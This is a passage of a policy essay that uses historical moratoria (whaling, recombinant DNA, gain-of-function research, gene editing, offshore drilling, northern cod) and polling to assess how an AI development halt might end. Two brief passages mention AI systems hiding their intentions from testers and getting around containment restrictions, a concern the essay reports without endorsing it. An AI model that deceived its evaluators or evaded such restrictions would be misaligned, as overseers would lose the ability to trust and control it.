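| Whales alive | Share of original stock | Yearly catch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 90% | 1,944 |
| 80,000 | 80% | 1,248 |
| 70,000 | 70% | 672 |
| 60,000 | 60% | 216 |
| 54,000 or fewer | 54% or less | 0 |

The catch limit falls much faster than the stock. If the stock falls by a third, from 90,000 whales to 60,000, the limit falls by almost nine-tenths.

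The whale biologists Hammond and Donovan describe how scientists tested the formula on simulated whale populations, with wrong assumptions about how whales breed and errors in the catch and survey data. Testing for data errors was a sensible precaution, because the Soviet Union had greatly under-reported its real catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales, as the IWC had learned by 1994.

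Nobody has a comparable formula for deciding when AI development could safely resume. Biologists knew roughly how whale populations behave, and if they set a catch limit too high, later surveys would probably reveal the mistake in time to correct it. Scher and colleagues' treaty would instead depend on experts' judgement about AI systems that don't exist yet. The IWC's members failed to act on a much clearer test than an AI halt is likely to have.

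### Why members never used the formula

Members accepted a draft of the procedure in 1992 but declined to adopt it in 1993, and Philip Hammond resigned as chairman of the IWC's Scientific Committee in protest. In the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), members accepted that the procedure completed the "main scientific component" of a plan for managing whaling. But they said they would not use it until they had also agreed on inspections, further rules for surveys and a way to keep total catches within the limits.

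Given the Soviet deception, it was reasonable to want inspectors. But seven years later, members were still negotiating how many ships should carry international observers, how to track the ships, whether to keep a DNA record of every whale killed, and who would pay.

In 2004 the IWC's chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a compromise under which the zero catch limits would lapse on a specific day, once the inspection scheme was in place. For an initial period of perhaps five years, countries could hunt only in their own waters. According to the IWC, critics thought the plan too weak on checking catches, animal welfare and research whaling. They also objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the moratorium.

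Without that link, whaling countries had little reason to make concessions. They could agree to every inspection their opponents asked for and still face catch limits of zero. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which would have lifted the moratorium. It needed 39 votes but received 23, with 29 against. A year later the working group reported that discussions were at an impasse, and the members planned no more formal work on the scheme.

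The marine biologist Sidney Holt, a prominent opponent of whaling, wrote that members had failed to implement a tested procedure for "essentially political" reasons, as they had not agreed on how to enforce the rules. The dispute was partly about enforcement, but by then many members did not want whaling to resume under any rules.

They tried again in 2010, with a package that would have allowed some whaling under agreed limits. According to the IWC (2010), catch limits and international trade were the hardest issues to settle. Japan later complained that it had agreed to reduce its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 by 2020, but other countries had insisted that it set a date to stop altogether.

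### From managing whales to protecting them

From the beginning, some members had wanted to end whaling. A witness told the US Congress soon after the 1982 vote that it would in effect end commercial whaling, "a goal long sought by the United States and other conservationist nations". The review clause therefore concealed a disagreement between members that had voted for a pause, or at least agreed to live with one, and members that saw the pause as the first step towards a ban.

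New members had made the vote possible. In 1972 the IWC had 14 member governments and rejected a United Nations conference's call for a ten-year moratorium. Its scientists thought they could not justify a ban covering every stock. By the 1982 meeting it had 37 members, many with no whaling industry.

Whaling countries and their allies also gained votes later. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. That was far short of the three-quarters majority needed to lift it, so the moratorium stayed in place. Neither side has since had enough votes to rewrite the rules, which favours the side that wants to keep them.

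In 2018 the opponents of whaling set out their aim in the Florianópolis Declaration. Members adopted it by 40 votes to 27, with four abstentions, and it reaffirmed the moratorium and called killing whales for research unnecessary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). It also described whaling as no longer a necessary economic activity. Japan then proposed allowing commercial hunting of stocks that the IWC's scientists considered healthy. Members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27, according to the diving organisation SSI's *Japan fails, whales benefit*.

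### How Norway, Iceland and Japan kept whaling

Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the zero limits in time, so the limits didn't apply to them. Norway has relied on its objection ever since. It hunted about 2,000 minke whales a year before the moratorium, according to EIA, a campaign group. For several years afterwards it caught only a few, under research permits, before resuming commercial hunting in 1993 with a catch of 157. EIA puts Norway's total catch since 1986 at more than 17,000, or roughly 450 a year. In 1995, 1996 and 1997 the IWC called on Norway to stop (IWC, 1998), and Norway responded by raising its quota. This broke no rule, because the treaty had let Norway opt out.

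Iceland didn't object in time, and it left the IWC in 1992. It tried to return in 2001 with a reservation, a statement that it would not accept the zero limits. The IWC's *2001 Annual Meeting* records that members refused the reservation by 19 votes to none, with three abstentions, and that 16 others declined to vote because they thought the vote illegal. In October 2002 members readmitted Iceland by 19 votes to 18. Mexico responded that it would not regard Iceland as a member.

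Iceland's reservation, reproduced in the IWC's *2002 Special Meeting*, included its own exit condition. Iceland would not allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while negotiations on the inspection scheme were making progress. But it could resume if the IWC completed the scheme and then failed to lift the moratorium "within reasonable time". Iceland evidently foresaw that its opponents might accept the scheme and still refuse to lift the moratorium. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006, the year the negotiations broke down.

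Japan withdrew its objection in 1986, after the United States threatened to restrict its fishing in American waters. It then began whaling under a different treaty rule, which lets any member issue permits to kill whales for scientific research and sell the meat. According to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan's first Antarctic programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Japan said the programme would provide a scientific basis for resolving the dispute over the moratorium. A review based on science thus gave Japan a reason, or an excuse, to keep hunting.

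In 2005 Japan started a second programme with yearly targets of 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010. By 2014 Japan had killed about 3,600 minkes under the programme, but only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. The International Court of Justice accepted that the programme was broadly scientific research, but found that Japan had not justified killing so many whales for it. The judges ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan had broken the zero catch limits, and they ordered it to revoke the permits. They listed the lack of an end date among the programme's faults.

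The ruling ended one programme but left the loophole open. Japan launched another programme in 2015, with an Antarctic quota of 333 minke whales a year, according to Arkansas Online (2018). An AI halt could have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues would allow some training above their limit for safety evaluations, and a government could use that exception to build the systems it wanted. Australia took 23 years to challenge Japan's research hunts in court, which would be far too slow for AI.

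On 26 December 2018 Japan announced that it was leaving the IWC. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that members had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite a legal obligation to do so "by 1990 at the latest". From July 2019, Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The Government of Japan promised in its *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) to calculate its catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure, the formula that IWC members had accepted but never used.

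### Catches before and after

Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. They killed 6,718 in 1986, when the moratorium took effect, and 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista, which uses IWC data. Of the 2023 total, IWC members killed 550 under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules, and non-members killed 294. Indigenous communities killed most of the rest in subsistence hunts, which the moratorium doesn't prohibit.

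About nine-tenths of the steep fall in these figures came before the moratorium began. By then, whalers had run short of the most valuable species, and governments had banned or limited many hunts. From 1986 to 2023 the catch fell by a further 82%. The moratorium probably caused much of that decline, though falling demand for whale meat also contributed.

The moratorium's effect on whale numbers is harder to isolate. About 50,000 humpbacks were migrating to Antarctic feeding grounds in September 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But the IWC had banned commercial humpback hunting in the 1960s, and their recovery began under that ban. The moratorium more clearly helped by protecting species that whalers were still hunting in the 1980s and by making it harder to pass off a protected whale as a legal one. Some other populations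 are still close to extinction.

### The moratorium in 2026

All 89 member governments sent delegates to the IWC's meeting in Hobart, Australia, in late September and early October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, supported by Palau, Togo and two other Caribbean countries, proposed a resolution that could have led towards renewed commercial whaling. Grenada, which had not sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026).

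Antigua had tried before, in 2022 and 2024. *Whose Whales?* (Gilkes, 2026), an article by an Antiguan conservationist, cites a June survey in which about two-thirds of people in Antigua and Barbuda opposed commercial whaling. After forty years, the moratorium has more support from the public there than from the government. At the 2024 meeting, members voted 37 to 12 for a resolution supporting the moratorium, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

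Iceland may soon give up whaling for its own reasons. Its whalers had killed 80 of their quota of 150 fin whales by early September 2026, but the government planned to introduce a bill in February 2027 to ban commercial whaling permanently (Williams 2026, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*). If parliament passes it, only Norway and Japan will still hunt whales commercially.

The IWC now works mostly on matters other than regulating whaling. It told the United Nations in its *Report from the International Whaling Commission on progress relevant to the Resolution* (2025) that the biggest threats to whales and dolphins lie outside its regulatory powers, and it described programmes on fishing nets, collisions with ships and underwater noise. Yet NOAA Fisheries, the US government's fisheries agency, still calls the moratorium a "temporary ban" on its web page *International Whaling Commission*.

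### Broken promise or conservation success?

Whaling countries argue that their opponents changed the moratorium's purpose after it began. They say they accepted a scientific review and waited for it to finish, then found that scientific agreement was not enough to lift the moratorium. The record mostly supports this complaint. IWC members added animal welfare and other issues to the negotiations, and some would not agree to lift the moratorium even with an inspection scheme in place. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard of integrity, such a change weakens the IWC's claim to rule.

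Japan's legal argument is less convincing, because members had promised only to assess the moratorium and consider changing it. They missed the 1990 deadline, but debated changes for decades and voted on several. A government that wants a guaranteed exit needs a clause that commits the parties to one.

The broken promise also explains less of the whaling than Japan's account suggests. Norway and Japan objected in 1982, before anyone could have broken it, and Japan's research hunts began three years before the 1990 deadline. The failed review could have caused only Iceland's departure and Japan's withdrawal. Japan stayed for 28 years after the deadline, perhaps because research permits still gave it whales. It also had practical reasons to leave when it did, including the expense of refurbishing an ageing fleet for the Antarctic, according to the Iruka & Kujira Action Network (2018), a Japanese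 campaign group.

Supporters of the moratorium reply that it should be judged by what happened to whales. The conservation group ORCA writes in *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026) that the moratorium is widely regarded as one of modern conservation's great achievements. Nearly every country obeys it, and the three exceptions kill far fewer whales than the industry once did. Governments may also change their minds in good faith. A government that supported a pause in 1982 to rebuild stocks could later conclude that whales are worth more alive, and the treaty did not require members to keep their earlier views.

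That is a good defence of the moratorium, but it would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to join an AI halt. The government would have to assume that its partners might also change their minds, so it would set the chance of an orderly resumption in the compliance condition close to zero. Matthew Barnett's fear that an AI moratorium would become permanent is easier to take seriously after a minority of members blocked the exit from the whaling moratorium.

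The moratorium survived this loss of trust largely because whaling was a small and shrinking business. When Japan left, it took a few hundred whales a year and stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so other countries had no reason to start whaling in response. By contrast, a government that left an AI halt might gain a lasting advantage over everyone who stayed. The countries that lost faith in the whaling moratorium were also the ones with whaling fleets. If the United States or China left an AI halt for similar reasons, the halt would fail even if nearly every other country kept complying.

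## Moratoria in biology, oil and fishing

Matthew Barnett made the strongest case against the idea that open-ended halts lose support and compliance. In 2023 he sorted past technology moratoria into those that were quickly lifted and those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. The first group included a 1974 pause in genetic engineering and a 2014 pause in funding for risky virus research. The second included nuclear testing, human cloning and the editing of genes that children inherit. If Barnett is right, an AI halt that survives its first year or two is more likely to become permanent than to collapse.

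Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite AI pause, defined as a legal restriction with no fixed expiry date that delays advanced AI by more than ten years, though not necessarily forever. Barnett's main reason was that nobody knows how to prove a new AI system safe, since it might hide its intentions from the people testing it. If governments demanded proof before resuming, they would keep extending the pause by default. They would also grow more hesitant each year, because the overhang would lead them to expect a bigger jump in capabilities when they lifted the pause. People who feared for their jobs might also support it.

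Barnett cites Germany's nuclear moratorium of March 2011 as an example of a pause that grew. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government shut its oldest reactors for three months. It then decided to close all the country's reactors, and the last three shut down in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the moratorium mostly revived an earlier plan.

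The objection that a pause could become locked in is compatible with the view that compliance would erode. Barnett also doubted that countries could sustain an AI pause for more than a few decades without something like a world government, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. A pause could therefore become permanent in countries with strong courts and fail everywhere else.

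One of Barnett's examples fits the typology badly. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 collapsed before the treaty of 1963, and the treaty banned fewer kinds of test, so it did not simply make the moratorium permanent. The five cases below are a harder test of the typology because they ended in different ways or haven't ended.

### Recombinant DNA: resuming under graded rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to add to *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

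In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until scientists understood the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. That condition was vague, but the letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year to discuss it.

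About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume if researchers matched the containment to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement* (Berg et al., 1975), the organisers' report on the meeting, described biological barriers as the most significant way to limit the spread of recombinant DNA. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and carry the new DNA on molecules that couldn't easily move to other bacteria. The organisers expected scientists to re-examine the containment levels "from time to time".

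In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines with two scales:

- **Physical containment** ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks where workers showered and changed clothes before leaving.
- **Biological containment** ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. For EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA going outside laboratory conditions. EK3 required further tests in animals to confirm this.

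Researchers could use a less secure laboratory if they used safer bacteria. To clone random pieces of DNA from most primate tissues, for example, they could use either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. NIH prohibited the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning the gene for botulinum toxin.

Research could resume under these containment levels because scientists only had to sort experiments by risk, rather than agree on whether the whole technology was safe. They could test the barriers by counting how many weakened bacteria survived, without putting anything dangerous in the bacteria. AI developers can't as easily test restrictions separately from the hazard, because a more capable system may also be better at getting around them.

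Not everyone accepted the scientists' judgement. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, banned the riskier experiments for three months, then extended the ban by another three. It let them resume in February 1977 after a panel of residents recommended extra safeguards. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were trying to clone the insulin gene broke the national rules by using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

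NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 the US government had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The guidelines lasted for half a century after the pause ended. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft replacement that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research".

The pause lasted seven months, and the scientists who called for it also helped decide how it would end. Few of them had commercial interests in the work yet, and a delay of a few months did them little harm. An AI halt, by contrast, would begin with hundreds of billions of dollars already committed.

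### Gain-of-function research: a disputed exit and a second halt

Gain-of-function research gives organisms new or stronger traits. The most controversial experiments make dangerous viruses more contagious or more deadly. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers responded in January 2012 with a voluntary pause in such work, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

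In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause would end when officials adopted a new policy on such research. They aimed to finish in under a year, allowing six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy, but took 38 months.

Exemptions made the U.S. pause on funding high-risk virus research easier to bear. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later approved funding for 10 of them case by case, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Meanwhile, the government's advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, and finished their recommendations in June 2016. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department,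 Health and Human Services, published eight criteria for reviewing proposals.

Several experts doubted that these criteria were strict enough. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, would have liked to see whether the new review worked before the pause ended. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but said researchers could too easily meet the requirement to show that no safer method would answer their question equally well. If they asked whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment could answer it, so they would always pass. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright objected that reviewers didn't have to find that the benefits outweighed the risks. The NIH director, Francis Collins,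 did not see the policy as "a particularly significant change".

NIH had referred only four projects for department-level review since 2018, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. Three went ahead in a modified form and the fourth got no funding. Few proposals may have been dangerous, or officials may have failed to refer some that were. In 2023 the auditors recommended standard terms for deciding which proposals needed review, but the department had not adopted them by December 2025.

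The Covid-19 pandemic and the argument over whether it started in a laboratory brought the dispute back into politics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House issued a new policy, which was due in 120 days. The White House missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

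The policy finally came out in July 2026. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund research that seeks or risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more contagious or recreating an extinct one, if serious harm to society could result. They may fund borderline projects if an independent body finds that the ban doesn't cover them. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* and called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The ban has no exit condition, though officials must review the policy at least every four years.

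For borderline projects, the 2025 suspension lasts until agencies have set up the review body and published guidance on how to apply the rules, but the policy gives two deadlines for the guidance. One passage gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, and another gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, uses the earlier deadline.

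In September 2026, 40 projects that NIH had suspended in 2025 were still on hold, and about half of them involved tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Even Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

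Barnett's example of a quickly lifted moratorium lasted more than three times as long as planned, and a stricter one followed seven years later. The exit condition, which the government met in 2017, required only that it adopt a policy, not that the policy satisfy the people who had wanted the pause. The pause in Sanders and Casar's AI bill would end similarly, once a regulator had written rules. A stronger review in 2017 might not have prevented the second halt, since the pandemic and a change of president probably mattered more.

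### Heritable genome editing: a ban that outlasted a breach

Doctors can already edit genes in some of a patient's cells, and the patient's children don't inherit those changes. Heritable editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. It could prevent some genetic diseases, but mistakes could affect later generations, and many people fear that parents would use it to choose traits unrelated to disease.

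Heritable human gene editing is Barnett's best case, although most of the restrictions on it didn't begin as a pause. Germany outlawed heritable changes in 1990, and a European convention prohibited them in 1997, long before the gene-editing tool CRISPR made them practical. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. They found no country that explicitly allowed it.

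In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit on genome editing called for something like a pause on editing embryos for pregnancy. They said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. Nobody has decided how to measure that consensus. In 2025, the signatories of the superintelligence statement set similar conditions for AI.

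In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the rules by editing embryos in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born that autumn, and a third child in 2019. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003 but set no clear penalty. A court found that He's team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

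He Jiankui's breach strengthened the rule rather than starting a race. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, partly because the editing was inaccurate and the girls had little to gain from it. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by screening embryos, so no country or clinic fell behind by refusing to copy him.

The breach also renewed the argument over how a halt should end. "Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing" (2019), by Lander, Baylis, Berg and others, proposed a global moratorium with a fixed term of perhaps five years. After that, each country could allow specific uses if it gave public notice, assessed them openly and judged that its society broadly agreed. In 2020 an international commission of scientists set out tests that a first clinical use should pass and recommended limiting it to serious diseases caused by a single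 gene. Governments now have outline technical criteria for ending the halt but haven't used them, as with the catch-limit formula for whales.

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing embryos. Their members were developing treatments for existing patients, so they had little to lose from a ban and could suffer if another scandal turned the public against gene editing. At least two American startups announced the same year that they wanted to research embryo editing, so the temptation to edit embryos may be growing.

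Britain partly relaxed even this ban in 2015, when parliament legalised mitochondrial donation. The procedure replaces a small, separate set of faulty genes in an egg or embryo with a donor's. Girls born this way can pass the donor's genes on to their children. By July 2025 doctors had reported eight births. Parliament approved this narrow medical use after years of scientific reviews and public consultation, and kept the wider ban.

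### Offshore drilling: renewed for 27 years, then dropped

In 1981 the US Congress stopped the government from leasing parts of the seabed off California for oil and gas drilling. The ban was a clause in a yearly spending law, so it would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it every year and gradually extended it to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and part of the Gulf of Mexico. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton added a ban of their own.

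Drivers had little reason to object while petrol was cheap. But the average US price rose from about $3 a gallon in February 2008 to $4.11 in July, and opinion moved quickly:

| Poll | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who put expanding energy production ahead of conservation (Pew Research Center) | 35%, February 2008 | 47%, June 2008 |
| Californians who favoured more drilling off their coast (Public Policy Institute of California) | 41%, July 2007 | 51%, July 2008 |

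President George W. Bush lifted the presidential ban in July. Democrats controlled Congress, and many wanted to keep the congressional ban. But the spending law that contained it expired on 30 September, five weeks before an election, and Democrats left the ban out of the next spending law.

Lifting the ban could not have brought prices down that year. In 2007 the government's energy statisticians estimated that opening these waters would have no significant effect on oil production or prices before 2030, because companies would need years to explore and build. Voters turned against the moratorium because it seemed connected to a cost they paid every week. People could turn against an AI halt in the same way if they blamed it for a recession or the lack of a cure for a disease, whether or not new AI systems would have helped.

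Petrol fell to about $1.60 by the end of 2008 as the economy collapsed, but Congress did not bring back the ban. A halt that lapses by default is easy to end, and its supporters then have to win a new vote to restore it. Opinion shifted again after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, causing a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. That July, only 36% of Californians favoured more drilling off their coast. By the end of 2025, the government had not sold a new lease off California or the Atlantic coast, so the legal end of the moratorium changed much less than either side had expected.

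Congress has also used its yearly spending laws to block heritable genome editing. Since late 2015, a clause in those laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Both this ban and the drilling ban needed renewing every year, but only the drilling ban faced a sudden, visible cost shared by millions of voters. A yearly vote gives opponents a regular chance to end a moratorium when the public turns against it, but it doesn't by itself make the moratorium short.

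### Northern cod: two years that became thirty-two

Northern cod live off Newfoundland and Labrador. Fleets from Canada and Europe caught about 800,000 tonnes of them in 1968, far more than the stock could replace. Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977 but set its quotas too high, partly because its scientists overestimated how many fish were left. By 1992 the stock had shrunk by more than 90%.

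On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year moratorium on cod fishing. It put about 30,000 people out of work, the largest mass layoff in Canadian history at the time. The government first offered them C$225 a week. Angry fishers tried to break into the room where Crosbie was speaking, and within weeks the government raised the maximum payment to C$406. From 1994 it spent another C$1.9 billion on a wider programme of income support and retraining for Atlantic fishing communities, but the money ran out in 1998 and the cod had not returned. Newfoundland and Labrador lost almost a tenth of its population between 1991 and 2001.

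The fishery could reopen only when the fish recovered, and each year ministers found that the stock had not. The closure therefore lasted a generation, although nobody had decided that in 1992. During the moratorium, the government allowed a small commercial fishery from 1999 until 2003, when the stock declined again, and a limited "stewardship" fishery from 2006. By 2023, with the moratorium still in place, boats could legally catch about 13,000 tonnes a year.

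The moratorium held for so long partly because its costs fell. Crab and shrimp became more plentiful after the cod collapsed, and by the end of the 1990s the province's catch was worth more than before the moratorium. Many boat owners could make a living from the new catch, though the money did not reach everyone who had lost work. Canada could also police most of the fishing grounds itself, without relying on a rival to keep its promise.

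A change in measurement led to the end of Canada's moratorium on northern cod. Canadian policy keeps fishing to a minimum when a stock is in the "critical zone", below a limit that scientists set. In 2023 government scientists built a new model with data going back to 1954, which led them to lower the limit. Their next assessment found that northern cod had been out of the critical zone since 2016, even though the stock had hardly grown since then. On 26 June 2024 the government declared the moratorium over and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes, which it more than doubled the following year.

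Conservation groups objected that the stock was still fragile and might decline. News reports later said department officials had recommended against ending the moratorium. The union for inshore fishers also opposed the decision because it let large offshore trawlers return, even though Ottawa had promised small boats the first 115,000 tonnes of any recovery. The people who had given up the most therefore thought others would benefit from ending the moratorium.

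The scientists had good reasons to revise their model, since the earlier one left out decades when cod were abundant. But even a justified change to a technical threshold can look politically convenient, particularly when ministers then go further than their officials advise. If an AI halt were set to end at some score on a safety test, each revision of the test would raise the same suspicion.

### How well Barnett's typology holds up

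Only the recombinant DNA pause ended as quickly as its organisers had hoped. The drilling and cod moratoria lasted for decades and then ended, so they fit neither of Barnett's groups, though they would count as indefinite under Barnett's definition of an AI pause. The typology is too simple, but the warning behind it is better supported. Halts that governments tied to a review or a recovery usually lasted much longer than announced, as did the whaling moratorium.

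In these cases, a government controlled the money or the territory, or the people who broke the rule gained little. Breaking the rule did not give anyone a lasting advantage over everyone else. The cases are therefore better evidence about a halt within one country than about a halt between rivals, and they don't show that lock-in is the most likely outcome of an AI halt.

The five cases also can't show how often moratoria harden, lapse or end well, because they were chosen for their different endings. They can't separate the effect of an exit condition from the effect of cost either, because the moratoria differed in both.

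| Moratorium | Stated term | Actual length | Exit condition | Who bore the cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | None, but a meeting within months | 7 months | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Researchers | Scientists agreed on graded safety rules |
| Gain-of-function funding | Under 1 year (goal) | 38 months | A new federal policy | Virologists | Officials adopted a disputed review, then imposed a new halt in 2025 |
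| Heritable genome editing | Usually none | Over 30 years in some countries | Safety and broad public agreement, where stated | Some families with genetic diseases | Still in force |
| US offshore drilling | 1 year, renewable | About 27 years | Lapse unless Congress renewed it | Oil companies and, many voters believed, drivers | Congress let it lapse after petrol prices rose |
| Northern cod | 2 years | 32 years | Recovery of the stock | Fishing communities and taxpayers | Ministers ended it after scientists lowered the limit |

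## Public support: AI polls and studies of fading compliance

An elected government could keep an AI halt going only while voters put up with it. American voters turned against the offshore drilling ban within months when petrol prices jumped in 2008. In late 2026 most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but nobody has lived under an AI halt, so polls can only measure how people feel about the idea. Better evidence on how support and compliance change over time comes from laboratory games and from the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments asked billions of people to follow unpleasant rules with no known end date.

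### Most Americans want AI to slow down

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Americans were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, but more pessimistic than optimistic about AI overall.

From 24 to 28 September, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%. The question was only about speed, so someone who answered "too fast" might want safety rules, a slower pace or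 a permanent ban.

When the same poll asked about the government's priorities, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. That is some comfort to supporters of a halt, who often hear that Americans would never accept one while China might be catching up. But people were rating a general aim, and they might answer differently after a news report that a Chinese laboratory had broken the halt.

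Other polls that autumn found majority support for measures that sound much stricter than slowing down. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026), published by a progressive news outlet, reported strong support for Sanders and Casar's bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published just before the midterm elections, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These results don't necessarily contradict the CBS poll, because a voter can want AI in general to continue at a slower pace and still want nobody to build superintelligence. Support for the whole bill also doesn't show how many people favor its temporary pause and how many favor its permanent ban.

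Support is broad, but few voters seem to care much about the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom thought AI was moving too fast. Yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had worked to defeat in a race for Congress. Bores had reason to hope AI would rank higher, which makes the low ranking more believable.

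A politician might therefore lose few votes by abandoning a halt. Keeping it might not lose many either, until voters connected it with something they cared about more, such as jobs. Until then, companies that wanted to resume training would have a stronger reason to lobby against the halt than most voters would have to resist them.

The public would also need to trust whoever decided when a halt should end. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. Either party could have trouble convincing the public that it had good reasons for extending or ending a halt.

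### Trends, wording and other countries

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan pollster, has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed nearly level as people got used to the technology, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. But Pew's question was about AI in daily life, and support for a pause could change even if concern about AI does not.

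Polls on a pause itself are harder to compare because their wording differs. After the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2023, the polling company YouGov tried several versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Between 58% and 61% of Americans supported it, and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording soon afterwards and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Wording alone may account for much of that difference, so a ten-point change between polls with different questions is weak evidence that people have changed their minds.

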